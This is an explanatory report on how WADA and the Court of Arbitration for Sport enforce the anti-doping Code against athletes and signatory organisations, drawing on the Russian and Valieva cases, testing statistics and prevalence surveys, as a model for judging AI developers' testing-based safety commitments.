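# Anti-doping compliance rulings by WADA and the Court of Arbitration for Sport, and what they offer for judging AI safety commitments

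## Who is bound by the anti-doping code, and to what

The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) is a private foundation under Swiss law that writes the common rules against doping in sport and monitors whether the organisations that have agreed to apply them do so. It was founded in 1999, has its registered seat in Lausanne and operates from Montreal. National agencies and sports federations collect nearly all the urine and blood samples, and laboratories accredited or approved by WADA analyse them. WADA itself tests athletes only in exceptional circumstances.

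The Olympic movement and governments control WADA together. They share the seats on its highest body, the Foundation Board, and by design each side pays half of the budget. This arrangement has led to quarrels over money and independence. A change to the anti-doping rules needs two-thirds of the Board and a majority of the votes cast on each side, so neither side can impose a change on the other. A smaller Executive Committee approves the technical standards and decides whether to accuse an organisation of breaking the rules.

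### The Code and the standards beneath it

The rules are set out in the World Anti-Doping Code. The Board adopted the first version in March 2003, and it took effect the following year. Full revisions came into force in 2009, 2015 and 2021, with narrower amendments in 2018 and 2019. The Board approved the newest version on 5 December 2025, according to Sport Integrity Australia (2026), the Australian government's anti-doping agency. That version, WADA's *2027 World Anti-Doping Code* (2026), applies from 1 January 2027, and every organisation that has accepted the Code must rewrite its own rules to match by then. In Euronews' *WADA prepares for new anti-doping code to take effect* (2026), published on 3 December, WADA's president, Witold Bańka, said more than 60 countries had not finished preparing.

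The International Standards rank below the Code and set out the technical detail on matters such as laboratories, testing, medical exemptions and education. They are also mandatory, but the Executive Committee can revise them after consultation without reopening the Code. Technical Documents and Technical Letters rank below the standards and are equally binding. Technical Documents can take effect on the day WADA publishes them, which is useful when laboratories need to run an extra analysis before reporting a positive result, for example. Only the guidelines and templates are optional. An organisation that accepts the Code therefore also accepts this process for making rules, and its duties can change considerably without any change to the Code itself.

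### Two kinds of breach

An athlete and an organisation can both break the Code, but in different ways and with different results.

The Code defines doping as any of eleven violations. The best known is the presence of a prohibited substance in an athlete's sample. Others, such as refusing to give a sample or missing three tests or location filings within twelve months, need no positive test. Several also apply to coaches, doctors and officials, including trafficking, tampering, complicity and retaliation against people who report doping. Athletes are strictly liable for the presence or use of a prohibited substance, meaning they are liable regardless of intent or fault. The consequences fall on the individual, who may lose results and medals and be banned from competition for years.

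The organisations that have accepted the Code, its signatories, make different promises. They must adopt rules that conform to it, fund a programme that works, pursue every potential violation within their authority and report to WADA on their own compliance. A national anti-doping organisation, which tests athletes and brings cases in one country, must also keep its operations free of interference from government and from sport. A single shortfall, even an incomplete answer to a request for compliance information, is a non-conformity, and the signatory gets a chance to correct it. If the signatory does not correct it, WADA can allege non-compliance, a formal status with consequences that range from a fine to a ban on the national flag at international events. WADA's *International Standard for Code Compliance by Signatories* (2025), the rulebook for cases against signatories, treats that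 step as a last resort.

One scandal can involve both individual violations and an organisation's non-compliance. According to *World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) v. Russian Anti-Doping Agency (RUSADA)*, the Court of Arbitration for Sport's 2020 award, the Russian scandal began with a German television documentary of December 2014 on systematic doping in Russian athletics. In July 2016 Richard McLaren, a professor whom WADA had appointed to investigate later allegations, reported that the Moscow laboratory had screened athletes' samples, found likely positives and recorded them as negative. Each athlete with a banned substance in a sample had committed an individual violation. The case that WADA brought in 2020, however, concerned whether RUSADA, Russia's national anti-doping organisation, had met its obligation to see the laboratory's authentic data delivered to WADA, so WADA did not have to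 prove that any particular athlete had doped.

The separation is less clean in practice, because athletes can have to compete without their flag when their national agency fails, even if no one has accused them of anything. The arbitrators held that such measures are not sanctions against the athletes, since they respond to the agency's failure and not to any misconduct by the athletes. This distinction is legally sound, though it probably doesn't comfort the athletes much.

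### How a private text binds anyone

The Code, which is neither a treaty nor a statute, binds people by agreement through a chain of contracts and memberships that starts with a signature.

The bodies that may sign the Code include the International Olympic Committee (IOC), the International Paralympic Committee, the international federations that govern each sport, national Olympic and Paralympic committees, organisers of major events, and national anti-doping organisations. Bodies outside the Olympic and Paralympic system can apply to sign if they meet certain conditions, such as helping to pay for their own monitoring. WADA cannot be a signatory because it monitors the signatories, so it accepts the Code through a separate declaration.

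A signatory must then write the Code into its own rules. It must adopt some parts without changing their substance, including the list of violations, the rules of proof, the sanctions on individuals and most of the rules on appeals, so that a swimmer and a weightlifter who test positive for the same drug are judged under the same rules. For the other parts, signatories have some freedom in how they carry out the Code's principles.

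International federations must then make compliance with the Code a condition of membership for their national federations. Each national federation must have rules under which athletes, and the coaches and doctors around them, agree to the anti-doping rules as a condition of taking part. Athletes agree by entering the competition, without signing the Code themselves. A player from a professional league who belongs to no federation must also agree to the rules to compete in the Olympic Games, and must be available for testing and provide whereabouts information beforehand. Australia adds a step in which Sport Integrity Australia drafts a national anti-doping policy that meets the Code, and the board of each recognised sport that needs such a policy formally adopts it.

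Much of the code's force comes from Olympic recognition. The IOC must require compliance from the international federations and national Olympic committees it recognises, and must withhold money or other benefits from those that fall short where the compliance rules call for it. A signatory may leave on six months' notice, but WADA then no longer counts it as compliant, so a federation that wants its sport in the Games has little real freedom to go. When a finding of non-compliance becomes final, all the other signatories must give effect to it within their own field, and they must make sure in advance that their statutes and hosting contracts allow them to. WADA does not award medals or stage championships, so it relies on the bodies that do, which have promised to carry out its decisions.

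This arrangement relies on a signatory's original consent to cover rules adopted later. RUSADA signed its declaration of acceptance on 27 September 2008, when the 2003 Code was in force, and a decade later WADA applied compliance rules to it that had not existed in 2008. The validity of those rules became a central issue in the 2020 case. One argument against them relied on the "rule of surprise", a Swiss contract doctrine that protects a party that accepts standard terms wholesale from unfavourable clauses it could not reasonably have expected. The Court of Arbitration for Sport held that the doctrine did not apply, because the idea of standard terms does not fit a contract whose parties pursue a common purpose. The 2003 Code, which RUSADA had accepted in full, also contained a clause allowing amendments by a two-thirds vote of the Board.

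### Governments, which do not sign

Governments are not part of this chain. Most of them cannot be parties to a private instrument, as WADA explains in a comment to the Code, so they support the Code by signing the Copenhagen Declaration of 2003, a statement of political commitment, and joining the International Convention against Doping in Sport, a treaty that UNESCO's member states adopted in 2005. Only the treaty binds them. The Code's article on governments lists expectations, such as letting doping control officers in and out of the country and not restricting WADA's access to samples and records.

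Sports bodies have some leverage over governments, because the IOC and the international federations may accept bids for their major events only from countries whose governments have joined the convention. The convention commits states to withhold support, where appropriate, from sports organisations that do not comply with the Code. Some governments also legislate. Australia's parliament passed an act on 15 October 2026 to implement the 2027 Code, although the Australian state is not a party to it.

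A government can obstruct enforcement of the Code without being answerable under it. In November 2017 Russia's sports minister and the head of its Olympic committee told WADA that it could not have the urine samples stored in the Moscow laboratory, because the Investigative Committee, a state criminal-investigation body, needed them as potential evidence. The Investigative Committee had not signed the Code, so WADA had no compliance procedure to use against it. The body WADA could hold to account was RUSADA, Russia's anti-doping agency, which was a signatory.

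### The Court of Arbitration for Sport

The Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) is a private arbitral court in Lausanne. Its authority rests on the parties' agreement, which athletes give through the rules of their sport and signatories give through the Code. Athletes' cases commonly reach CAS on appeal from another panel's ruling. A dispute over a signatory's compliance goes directly to CAS, and CAS, not WADA, decides whether the signatory is non-compliant and what should follow. Each side appoints one arbitrator, and those two nominate a president from a list that CAS keeps for such cases. In 2020 WADA appointed Luigi Fumagalli, a law professor in Milan, and RUSADA appointed Hamid Gharavi, a Paris lawyer; Mark Williams, an Australian judge, presided. Others with a stake can ask to join, as two groups of Russian athletes, 44 people in all, did in that case. The award is final and takes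 effect at once, but it can be challenged under Swiss law before the Swiss Federal Tribunal, the country's highest court.

### Why organisations had little to fear before April 2018

For its first fourteen years the Code was much harder on athletes than on the organisations that policed them. On 18 November 2015, after an independent commission had reported widespread cheating in Russian athletics, WADA's Foundation Board declared RUSADA non-compliant. The Board made that finding itself, without a court, and also suspended the Moscow laboratory's accreditation. The case showed that the Code had no graded set of consequences for a non-compliant signatory and no procedure for an independent body to impose them.

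Other bodies had to impose heavier penalties. In December 2017 the IOC suspended the Russian Olympic Committee, fined it 15 million US dollars and barred sports ministry officials from the 2018 Winter Games. The IOC acted on the findings of its own commission, and the committee it suspended was a different body from the one WADA had declared non-compliant two years earlier.

By then, WADA had started to build powers of its own. Its Board endorsed a framework of consequences in November 2016, and a paper for governments, WADA's *Compliance Framework of Consequences with UNESCO Convention Against Doping in Sport* (2017), argued for stronger measures against states party to the convention as well as against signatories. The Board needed new rules before it could impose penalties, so the drafting work it approved in May 2017 involved amending the Code and writing a new International Standard,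 as the International Paralympic Committee's *WADA Foundation Board take decisive action for clean sport* (2017) reported. WADA adopted both that November, and they took effect on 1 April 2018. WADA specified that the revised articles covered signatories declared non-compliant from that date on. Inside the Games, a news site on Olympic sport, reported that day that international federations and organisers of major events could now face concrete punishment for the first time, having previously risked only a statement of non-compliance.

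The new standard copied the athletes' procedure as far as its drafters thought practicable, and some people thought it might prove too strict for small organisations. Jonathan Taylor, then head of the committee that reviews compliance cases for WADA, confirmed in March 2018 that the system would cover every instance of non-compliance. The Sports Integrity Initiative (2018) pointed out that this could include a failure to publish annual testing statistics, and described concern about the budgets of smaller and poorer signatories. The 2027 Code partly addresses that concern by capping a signatory's fine at 100,000 US dollars or a tenth of its yearly budget, whichever is lower, unless it has failed a requirement in the most serious category.

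### Testing-based AI commitments

Some artificial intelligence (AI) developers publish a safety framework, a document setting out which dangers they test for and what they will do at given results. A testing-based AI commitment is a developer's promise to run specified tests on a model, or to act in a specified way when a test result crosses a threshold. A hypothetical developer might promise to measure before each release how much a model helps an untrained person make a biological weapon, and to hold back any model that scores above a stated level until certain safeguards are in place. The developer would break that promise by skipping the test or by releasing a high-scoring model without those safeguards, but not merely by getting a high score. The breach is therefore more like a signatory's failure than an athlete's positive sample. The question is which parts of the anti-doping system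 could help an outsider judge whether a developer has kept its word.

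## How a doping test becomes a proven violation

Anyone judging an AI commitment that relies on testing would have to prove what a test had shown, as anti-doping bodies routinely do. One sample that led to a proven violation came from Kamila Valieva, a Russian figure skater who was 15 when RUSADA tested her on 25 December 2021. The case took more than two years.

### Choosing the athlete and taking the sample

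An organisation with authority over an athlete may demand a sample at any time and place. A national anti-doping organisation has that authority over its country's athletes and any other athlete in the country. International federations and organisers of major events have it over athletes who compete under their rules. WADA asks testers to have a serious and specific suspicion before testing an athlete between 11 p.m. and 6 a.m., unless the athlete has agreed to a test at that hour. However, an athlete who tests positive cannot argue in defence that the suspicion was too weak.

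No organisation can test everyone often, so each plans how to spread its tests across sports, athletes and times of year, according to the risk of doping. The athletes it most wants to test go into a registered testing pool. They must report in advance where they will be and name a 60-minute slot each day when a tester can find them. According to WADA's *2027 World Anti-Doping Code and International Standards Implementation Guide*, the 2027 rules require them to file these details, including a main training location, by the 15th of the month before each quarter begins. Most athletes who answered a consultation in 2025 thought that dropping the training location would make accurate filing easier. WADA kept the requirement, partly because testers are easier to predict if they can visit athletes only at home.

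Surprise tests matter most during training, when an athlete can dope and then let the drug clear before a competition. World Aquatics, the swimming federation, had collected 5,345 samples in 2025, 4,073 of them outside competition. Valieva gave her sample in competition, at the Russian championships in St Petersburg.

The collection procedure is designed to give no one a chance to swap or dilute the urine. An escort keeps the athlete in sight from notification, and an officer of the same sex watches the athlete provide the sample. The athlete picks a sealed kit, divides the urine between an A bottle and a B bottle, and closes both. The bottles and the laboratory's paperwork carry a code number instead of a name, so an analyst who wanted to favour or harm a particular athlete would first have to learn whose sample it was. Evading or refusing a test normally brings a four-year ban, the same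 length as the standard ban for a steroid, so avoiding the test doesn't help the athlete.

### In the laboratory

Only a laboratory that WADA has accredited or approved can establish that a banned substance was present in a sample. The organisation handling the case chooses the laboratory, and the athlete has no say. Valieva's sample, for example, went to the laboratory in Stockholm.

Laboratories must pass regular checks on samples that WADA prepares, and one that does badly can lose its accreditation. In a blind check, the staff know they are being tested but not what the sample contains. In a double-blind check, the sample is disguised as an athlete's, so the staff cannot give it special care. Both kinds can reveal missed substances and false positives. They measure competence better than honesty, because a laboratory can analyse every sample correctly and then report different results,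 as the Moscow laboratory did.

The laboratory opens the A bottle first, screens the urine for every substance it tests for, and retests any suspicious result on a fresh portion. A confirmed result is an adverse analytical finding, commonly called a positive test. The athlete can then ask for an analysis of the B bottle. If the B sample does not confirm the A sample, the charge that a banned substance was present fails, and any suspension based on it ends. An athlete who waives the B analysis accepts the A result as sufficient proof.

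For most substances, any quantity that the laboratory reports is a violation. But some substances that are permitted in limited amounts, such as the asthma drug salbutamol, have a decision limit, and the laboratory reports a positive only if the measured concentration exceeds it. For certain others, WADA tells laboratories not to report an estimated concentration below a minimum reporting level, mainly to screen out traces from known contaminants, such as growth promoters in meat. Once the laboratory has reported a positive, the athlete cannot argue that the true concentration may have been slightly under the reporting level.

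The Stockholm laboratory found trimetazidine, a heart drug, in Valieva's sample. It reported the result about six weeks after the sample was collected, during the Beijing Winter Olympics, where she was competing.

### From a finding to a charge

Before charging an athlete who tests positive, the organisation must check whether the athlete holds a therapeutic use exemption, permission to take a banned substance for a medical condition. Exemptions are not automatic. China's national agency granted 53 of the 160 applications it received in 2025 (CHINADA, 2026). The organisation also checks for any apparent departure from the standards for testing or laboratory work, and whether the athlete might have taken the drug by a permitted route.

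If none of this explains the finding, the organisation notifies the athlete and, for the more serious substances, must impose a provisional suspension. The old rules required it to do so "promptly", but WADA found that this often took a long time. From 2027 the suspension comes with the first notification. The athlete can ask to have it lifted, for example by showing that the case will probably end without a violation or without fault. In Valieva's case RUSADA's disciplinary committee lifted the suspension within a day, and CAS arbitrators at the Games refused to restore it, so she skated in the individual event with the case still open.

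Many cases never reach a hearing. Under the 2027 Code, an athlete who admits the violation and accepts the proposed consequences within 20 days of the charge gets a quarter off the ban, up to one year. Otherwise the case goes to a panel that must be independent of the organisation bringing it. International-level athletes can appeal directly to CAS. Others go first to a national appeal body, and from 2027 they can then appeal to CAS. WADA made that change after a human rights adviser, the barrister Michael Beloff, concluded that athletes must have the same final right of appeal as WADA.

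### What the organisation has to prove

Under strict liability, the organisation has to prove only that the substance was in the athlete's body. The athlete cannot argue in defence that the drug does not improve performance. WADA can ban a substance that meets any two of three criteria: it may enhance performance, it may harm health, or its use violates the spirit of sport. WADA's decision to ban a substance is final.

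The organisation must prove the violation to the "comfortable satisfaction" of the panel, which takes into account the seriousness of the allegation. This standard is higher than the balance of probabilities but lower than proof beyond reasonable doubt. WADA says most countries apply a comparable standard in professional misconduct cases. The standard isn't defined as a percentage, so two panels could reasonably require different levels of certainty.

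In practice, anti-doping organisations rely heavily on two presumptions that panels apply, namely that WADA's approved analytical methods are scientifically valid and that accredited laboratories have followed the laboratory standard. To contest the result, an athlete must show, on the balance of probabilities, that the laboratory departed from the standard and that the departure could reasonably have caused the positive finding. If the athlete shows both, the organisation must prove to the panel's comfortable satisfaction that the departure did not cause the finding. An athlete who wants to challenge a method's scientific validity must first notify WADA, which may join the case to defend the method.

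Mistakes that could not have caused the positive test do not help the athlete. For example, if an agency neglected its duty to educate athletes about doping, WADA may open a compliance case against the agency, but the test result stands. Otherwise, any administrative failure could invalidate good evidence. But this also means an athlete can lose a case to an organisation that has broken the rules too.

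### How fault changes the ban

The panel considers fault after it has found a violation, when it decides the length of the ban. WADA divides banned substances into specified ones, which an athlete is more likely to have taken for a reason other than performance, and non-specified ones, which include steroids. Generally, the athlete has to prove that a violation involving a non-specified substance was unintentional, while the anti-doping organisation has to prove that one involving a specified substance was intentional.

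| What the parties can show under the 2027 Code | Ban for a first violation |
|---|---|
| Non-specified substance, and the athlete cannot explain it | 4 years |
| Non-specified substance; the athlete proves how it got there and that the use had nothing to do with sport, but cannot disprove intent | 3 years |
| Non-specified substance; the athlete proves how it got there and disproves intent | 2 years, open to reduction |
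| Specified substance, and the organisation cannot prove intent | 2 years, open to reduction |
| Contaminated source and no significant fault | From a reprimand to 2 years |
| Recreational drug on WADA's list of substances of abuse, taken out of competition and unrelated to performance | 2 months |
| No fault or negligence at all | None |

Intent includes recklessness, which means knowing that something carries a significant risk of a violation and plainly disregarding that risk. A finding of no fault is very hard to get. Sabotage by a competitor might qualify if the athlete had taken every care. A contaminated vitamin pill normally would not, because athletes have been warned about supplements. Sabotage by a spouse or coach normally would not either, because athletes are responsible for the people they trust with their food. WADA reviewed about 3,000 cases a year between 2021 and 2024, and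 on average fewer than 19 a year ended in a no-fault decision. Even after a no-fault finding, an athlete in an individual sport who tested positive in competition loses the result of that competition.

Valieva's case was decided at this second stage. She argued that the drug had come from her grandfather, who took it for his heart. A Russian disciplinary tribunal found that she bore no fault. WADA appealed, and in January 2024 CAS ruled that she had not shown, on the balance of probabilities, that the violation was unintentional. Trimetazidine is a non-specified substance, so the ban was four years. CAS also annulled her results from the day of the sample onward, including those from Beijing. Her age did not shorten the ban because the rules had no separate provision for a minor who had failed to disprove intent. WADA welcomed the ruling but said that it shared the frustration of those affected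 at how long the case had taken, and that it had pushed for a quicker resolution at every stage.

Two panels looked at the same laboratory result and reached opposite ends of the scale. Neither had to say that the laboratory was wrong.

### Contamination

As laboratories detect smaller traces, more athletes test positive for something they could have picked up by accident. WADA accepts that this is a real problem, but says many athletes who did dope use contamination as an excuse, a legal defence or both. Panels have handled these cases inconsistently. The 2027 Code changes the rules in several places.

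The reduced range of sanctions, from a reprimand to a two-year ban, used to cover only contaminated products. It now covers any contaminated source, including food, physical contact with another person and contact with objects that person has handled. The source must have been unforeseeable. For a medicine or supplement, the banned ingredient must not appear on the label or in anything "a reasonable artificial intelligence or comparable search" would find, so an athlete who never searched may not qualify. The athlete must still prove the source and the absence of significant fault. The wider definition might have covered the kind of accident Valieva described, but she would still have lacked the necessary proof.

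Some athletes cannot find the source of the banned substance. A new provision lets a panel halve the four-year ban in exceptional cases if reliable scientific evidence shows that the finding was incompatible with intentional use. The athlete must prove this to the comfortable-satisfaction standard, which normally applies to the anti-doping organisation. A tiny concentration with signs of very recent intake might be enough, as might earlier and later samples that rule out traces left from a larger dose. A clean testing history and character witnesses are not enough without such evidence, and hair tests are unlikely to help. This route is still the "narrowest of corridors", as earlier panels called it.

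The Code also makes it harder for a national agency to drop a case quietly, a change that followed the dispute over 23 Chinese swimmers. An agency that wants to close a case, for example because several athletes probably ate the same contaminated food, must now notify the athletes, impose any mandatory suspension and ask an independent legal expert for an opinion. It can still close the case against the expert's advice, but WADA and others can appeal to CAS. If CAS then finds a violation, the agency must pay the other side's costs and may itself face a non-compliance case.

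### What a clean test does not prove

All these safeguards concern positive results. A negative result gets much less scrutiny and proves much less than people often assume. It means the laboratory did not find a reportable amount of any substance it tested for in the urine or blood the athlete gave on one occasion.

Suppose that an athlete uses a drug that is detectable on 10% of days, and that testers come on days chosen at random. Each test has a 90% chance of missing the drug. Five independent tests all miss it with probability 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or about 59%, so the chance of catching the user at least once is

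1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup> ≈ 41%.

The user is more likely than not to finish the year with a clean record. The testers would need 29 visits to raise the chance of detection to 95%.

Few athletes are tested even five times. World Aquatics' programme averaged three samples per athlete in 2025. In weightlifting, a sport with a long history of doping, the international federation reported 2,394 tests on 1,150 athletes, or about two each (IWF, 2026). On the same assumptions, three tests would catch 27% of users and two would catch 19%. These figures are based on averages, and leading athletes are tested more often than the rest.

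The calculation also assumes that nobody is trying to evade detection. A user who knows how long a drug takes to clear, or who is warned of a visit, is less likely to be caught than the calculation suggests. Testers can also improve their odds by acting on tips or returning soon after an odd result.

A clean record is still some evidence that an athlete isn't using the drug. If one athlete in five in some group uses it, passing five such tests lowers the chance that a member of the group is a user only from 20% to about 13%. The negative results are also provisional, because WADA or the organisation that collected a sample can store it and have it analysed again years later, when a better method may detect what the first one missed.

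### The blood passport

Testers use the athlete biological passport to look for a drug's effects on the body, because the drug itself is detectable for only a short time. For example, erythropoietin (EPO), a hormone that makes the body produce more red blood cells, can disappear within days, but its effects on the blood last for weeks.

Testers take blood from the athlete repeatedly over months and years. The laboratory measures several values in each sample, including the concentration of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen, and the share of young red cells. EPO raises that share, while a transfusion lowers it because the body has more blood than it needs and slows its own production. Software calculates the range in which the athlete's next value should fall. At first the range is based mostly on data from other people, but the athlete's own history counts for more with each sample.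 A man whose haemoglobin has always stayed between 14 and 15 grams per decilitre would stand out at 16.5, although that value is normal for many healthy men.

Altitude, illness and dehydration can all shift an athlete's values, so an unusual value is not enough to prove a violation. If the software flags one clean profile in a hundred, it will flag about a hundred among 10,000 clean athletes. Experts review the profile without knowing whose it is, and three of them must agree that doping is the likely explanation, after considering any explanation the athlete offers. The anti-doping organisation then charges the athlete with using a banned substance or method, rather than with its presence in a sample, because no laboratory has detected one. It must still prove the charge to the hearing panel's comfortable satisfaction.

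*Doping Prevalence in Sport from Indirect Estimation Models* (Sagoe, Cruyff and colleagues, 2026) notes that the passport is very sensitive to confounding factors and that organisations use it mainly in endurance sports. An athlete who takes small, steady doses may also stay inside the predicted range.

### Testing figures and anonymous surveys

WADA publishes the number of samples and positive findings every year. In 2018, laboratories analysed 344,177 samples, of which 4,896 (1.42%) tested positive (WADA, 2020). Sagoe and colleagues put the usual annual rate at about 1%. Sanctioned violations that began with a positive test total roughly 60% of the positive findings.

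Positive rates vary widely between countries in the latest figures, for 2024. India's agency collected 7,113 samples, of which 260 were positive, according to Dawn's *WADA names India worst doping offender for third straight year* (2025). National Herald's *India tops global doping violations list in WADA 2024 testing report* noted that this rate, about 3.7%, was the highest among countries with more than 5,000 tests. Srivastava's *India tops world body's doping numbers again* (2025) reported 43 positives in 24,214 samples for China, or 0.2%. India's rate was about twenty times China's. This could reflect more doping, but the agencies may also test different sports, choose their targets with different skill or give different amounts of warning, and positive rates alone cannot separate these explanations.

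Trends are also hard to interpret. Positive findings in weightlifting fell from 28 in 2023 to 14 in 2024 and 7 in 2025, although the number of athletes tested rose in 2025. Lifters may have stopped doping, or some may have become better at avoiding detection.

Researchers have therefore tried asking the athletes, but a doper has every reason to lie, even in an anonymous survey. *A Comparison of the Cheater Detection and the Unrelated Question Models* traces one solution, the randomised-response technique, to the statistician Stanley Warner. Chance decides which statement each person answers, and only that person sees the outcome. The researcher can't tell from a "yes" whether that person doped, but can still estimate the rate for the group.

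One version pairs the doping question with a harmless one, such as whether a relative's birthday falls in the first half of the month. Let *p* be the chance that an athlete gets the doping question, *q* the known rate of "yes" to the harmless one, and *λ* the share of all athletes who answer "yes". If *π* is the share who have doped, then

*λ* = *pπ* + (1 − *p*)*q*, and so *π* = (*λ* − (1 − *p*)*q*) / *p*.

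With *p* at two-thirds, *q* at one-half and 40% of athletes answering "yes", the estimate is 35%.

In the best-known survey of this kind, published in 2018, Tübingen psychologist Rolf Ulrich and colleagues questioned 2,167 athletes at two events in 2011, the World Championships in Athletics and the Pan-Arab Games in Doha. They estimated that 43.6% of athletes at the World Championships and 57.1% at the Pan-Arab Games had doped in the past year, according to *Erythropoiesis-Targeted Doping in Sports*. Drug tests at the same events were positive in 0.5% and 3.6% of cases, respectively.

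Later work has challenged these estimates. Petróczi, Cruyff and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden figures*, revisited them with results from another indirect method, the single sample count, in which athletes see the doping question among several harmless ones and report only their total number of "yes" answers. The two methods gave markedly different results. Ulrich, Cléret and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the Prevalence of Doping Among Elite Athletes*, reanalysed both sets of data and criticised the single sample count in turn. Sagoe and colleagues, several of whom also worked on *Hidden figures*, see no objective criterion for choosing between conflicting estimates like these.

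Their own meta-analysis pooled 34 studies with 46,052 participants. Among competitive athletes in multi-sport samples, it estimated that 14.1% had doped in the past year (95% confidence interval 8.9% to 21.1%) and 22.6% had doped at some point. Most of the studies came from Europe, many from Germany. The athletes ranged from local to international level, and the survey questions defined doping differently.

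The more serious weakness is that many people don't follow the instructions. Fewer than half of the studies measured how often this happened, and the average rate in those that did was 28.8%. People who answer at random pull the estimate towards 50%. In the worked example above, if 28.8% answered at random and nobody had doped, the formula would still return an estimate of 14%. That is a worst case, because some of those who break the instructions are probably dopers who answer "no" to be safe, which lowers the estimate. Still, the pooled figure deserves less confidence than its interval suggests, and the 2011 estimates, both close to 50%, deserve even less.

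Direct questions avoid the confusion, but people tend to lie and under-report when asked outright. *Doping Prevalence among U.S. Elite Athletes Subject to Drug Testing* (2024) found that between 6.5% and 9.2% of the athletes reported using a banned substance or method in the past year without a medical exemption, depending on how inconsistent answers were treated. For the most serious substances and methods, the figure was 2.9%. Because of under-reporting, these numbers are more likely to be too low than too high, at least for elite American athletes.

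The surveys disagree widely, but even the lowest overall estimate is several times the rate of positive tests. The detection calculation shows how both can be right. If 14.1% of athletes doped and each was detectable on 10% of days, 1.4% of random tests would be positive, which was the worldwide rate in 2018. The match is partly luck, because the 10% is an assumption and some positive tests are accidents. The 43.6% estimate is consistent with the 0.5% of positive tests at the 2011 championships only if a test caught the average user about once in 87 attempts. That rate is low but possible for an event whose date every athlete knew in advance.

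## How WADA declares a signatory non-compliant

Testers catch only a small share of the athletes who dope, so much depends on how well each agency chooses whom to test and when. WADA checks that work under the International Standard for Code Compliance by Signatories (the compliance standard). It handled its cases of 2025 and early 2026 under the April 2024 version. A new version, with the same main steps, applies from 1 January 2027.

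Most of the procedure is slow and gives a signatory several chances to correct a fault. A signatory that does so normally faces no consequences. The final stage is much stricter, and a signatory that does not answer the final notice within 21 days loses its case without a hearing.

### How WADA looks for faults

WADA sends each signatory a compliance questionnaire at most once every three years. The signatory assesses its own programme and attaches documents. WADA then compares the answers with other sources, such as ADAMS, the online database in which agencies file their test records. If the answers reveal no fault, WADA confirms this in writing, but it can still act on anything it finds later by other means.

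In an audit, WADA's auditors usually spend two or three days at the signatory's offices, though they can also work by video or in writing. They ask for examples of the agency's work and compare them with its questionnaire answers. On the last day they present their first findings, so the agency can start making corrections before the written report arrives. WADA gives at least a month's notice of a visit, which would defeat the purpose of a doping test. An agency can tidy its files in a month, but it can't easily fabricate a year of testing, because the form for each test should have reached the database within 21 days.

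Between audits, WADA can demand information from a signatory that appears to be breaking one of the more serious requirements. The signatory normally has 21 days to answer. WADA's staff also review testing plans, medical exemptions and decisions to drop cases, send observers to the Olympic Games, and follow up tips from whistleblowers, journalists and police.

WADA rarely opens a compliance case over one bad decision about an athlete. It first warns the signatory after several such decisions, and it goes further only if the signatory does nothing to prevent more of them or makes another. For an agency that wrongly clears a single athlete, an appeal against that decision is therefore a greater risk than a compliance case.

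WADA's staff rank signatories by risk because they cannot monitor all of them equally. More than 200 national Olympic committees have accepted the Code, along with the federations and national anti-doping agencies, and WADA's budget for 2027 is 56.3 million US dollars, according to Mile A Minute's *WADA's 2027 budget rises to $56.3 million* (2026). Staff may consider how much doping would help in a given sport, a country's doping history, its athletes' results, or whether it is about to host a major event. Every signatory must comply in full whether or not it is a priority, but a small federation's faults could easily go unnoticed for years.

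### Three grades of requirement

WADA grades each requirement as General, High Priority or Critical, according to its importance to anti-doping. The grade determines how long a signatory has to correct a fault and the consequences if it doesn't. The periods below are maximums, and WADA can choose whether to grant the final correction period, called the watchlist.

| Grade | Examples of requirements | First deadline | Extension | Watchlist |
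|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | Keeping records of education work; naming someone responsible for data protection | 9 months | 3 months | 4 months |
| High Priority | Recording who handled each sample; publishing the outcome of cases within 20 days; keeping a national agency independent of government and sport | 6 months | 3 months | 4 months |
| Critical | Adopting rules that match the Code; testing without notice; pursuing possible violations; filing test forms within 21 days; answering WADA's questions | 3 months | 3 months | 4 months |

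Some of these gradings are surprising. Paying laboratories on time and evaluating the education programme are Critical, but a national agency's independence is only High Priority, even though political interference was central to the Russian scandal. One possible reason is that WADA can easily check whether an agency has paid a bill or written a report, while improper influence is hard to see. Serious interference would also tend to damage work graded Critical, such as the pursuit of violations.

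The list of Critical requirements is supposed to be complete, but its last entry covers anything else that the Executive Committee "exceptionally sees fit to impose" as Critical. WADA places other unlisted requirements in one of the two lower grades by comparing them with the listed examples. A signatory can contest a grading inside WADA and finally before CAS.

### Correction, the committee and the watchlist

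When WADA finds faults, it sends the signatory a corrective action report listing the faults, the required corrections and the deadlines. The signatory keeps its compliant status at this stage. If it misses the first deadline, WADA gives it one extension, which it lengthens only if events outside the signatory's control make correction impossible. A fault in the signatory's rules or in national legislation has a first deadline of three months, but the watchlist period can then last nine months instead of four. Organisers of major events get shorter first deadlines because their faults matter most before the event begins.

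The periods in the table add up to ten months for a Critical fault and 16 months for a General one. Cases can take considerably longer, because these totals leave out the time WADA needs to write reports and convene committees. WADA can also set new deadlines for all the faults when more are discovered, and a dispute over a finding pauses the deadlines until WADA's committees have dealt with it.

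If a signatory still has not corrected its faults, its case goes to the Compliance Review Committee. This committee exists because the Executive Committee consists largely of representatives of sport and governments, some of whom may have an interest in the country or federation concerned. Members of the review committee must declare conflicts of interest and stay out of the cases affected. The committee decides for itself whether the faults are real and whether WADA's staff graded them correctly, considers the signatory's explanation, and weighs how any consequences would affect athletes. It then recommends whether WADA should allege non-compliance.

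The Executive Committee has the final say within WADA, but before it can reject the review committee's recommendation, it must send the case back with its reasons and wait for the review committee to reconsider. WADA must publish both the recommendation and the decision within 14 days, so anyone can see when the Executive Committee has overruled the review committee. The Executive Committee also appoints the review committee's members, which limits the separation between the two. In September 2025 it reappointed the review committee's chair, Henry Gourdji, for another two years from January 2026.

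The review committee can recommend the watchlist if the signatory presents a convincing plan to correct everything in time. The Executive Committee then votes once, at the start. If the review committee finds at the deadline that faults remain, WADA sends the formal notice without another vote. This removes an opportunity for lobbying, because a government that wants to protect its agency cannot ask the Executive Committee for a few more months.

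In urgent cases, WADA can skip or shorten these steps. It must use a fast-track procedure for a Critical fault when it considers immediate action necessary to protect confidence in a sport, an event or a signatory's anti-doping work. It may also use the procedure when a signatory repeats an earlier fault. If WADA fears that someone will destroy evidence, it can ask CAS for temporary measures without telling the signatory and before the Executive Committee has considered the case.

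### The formal notice and the 21 days

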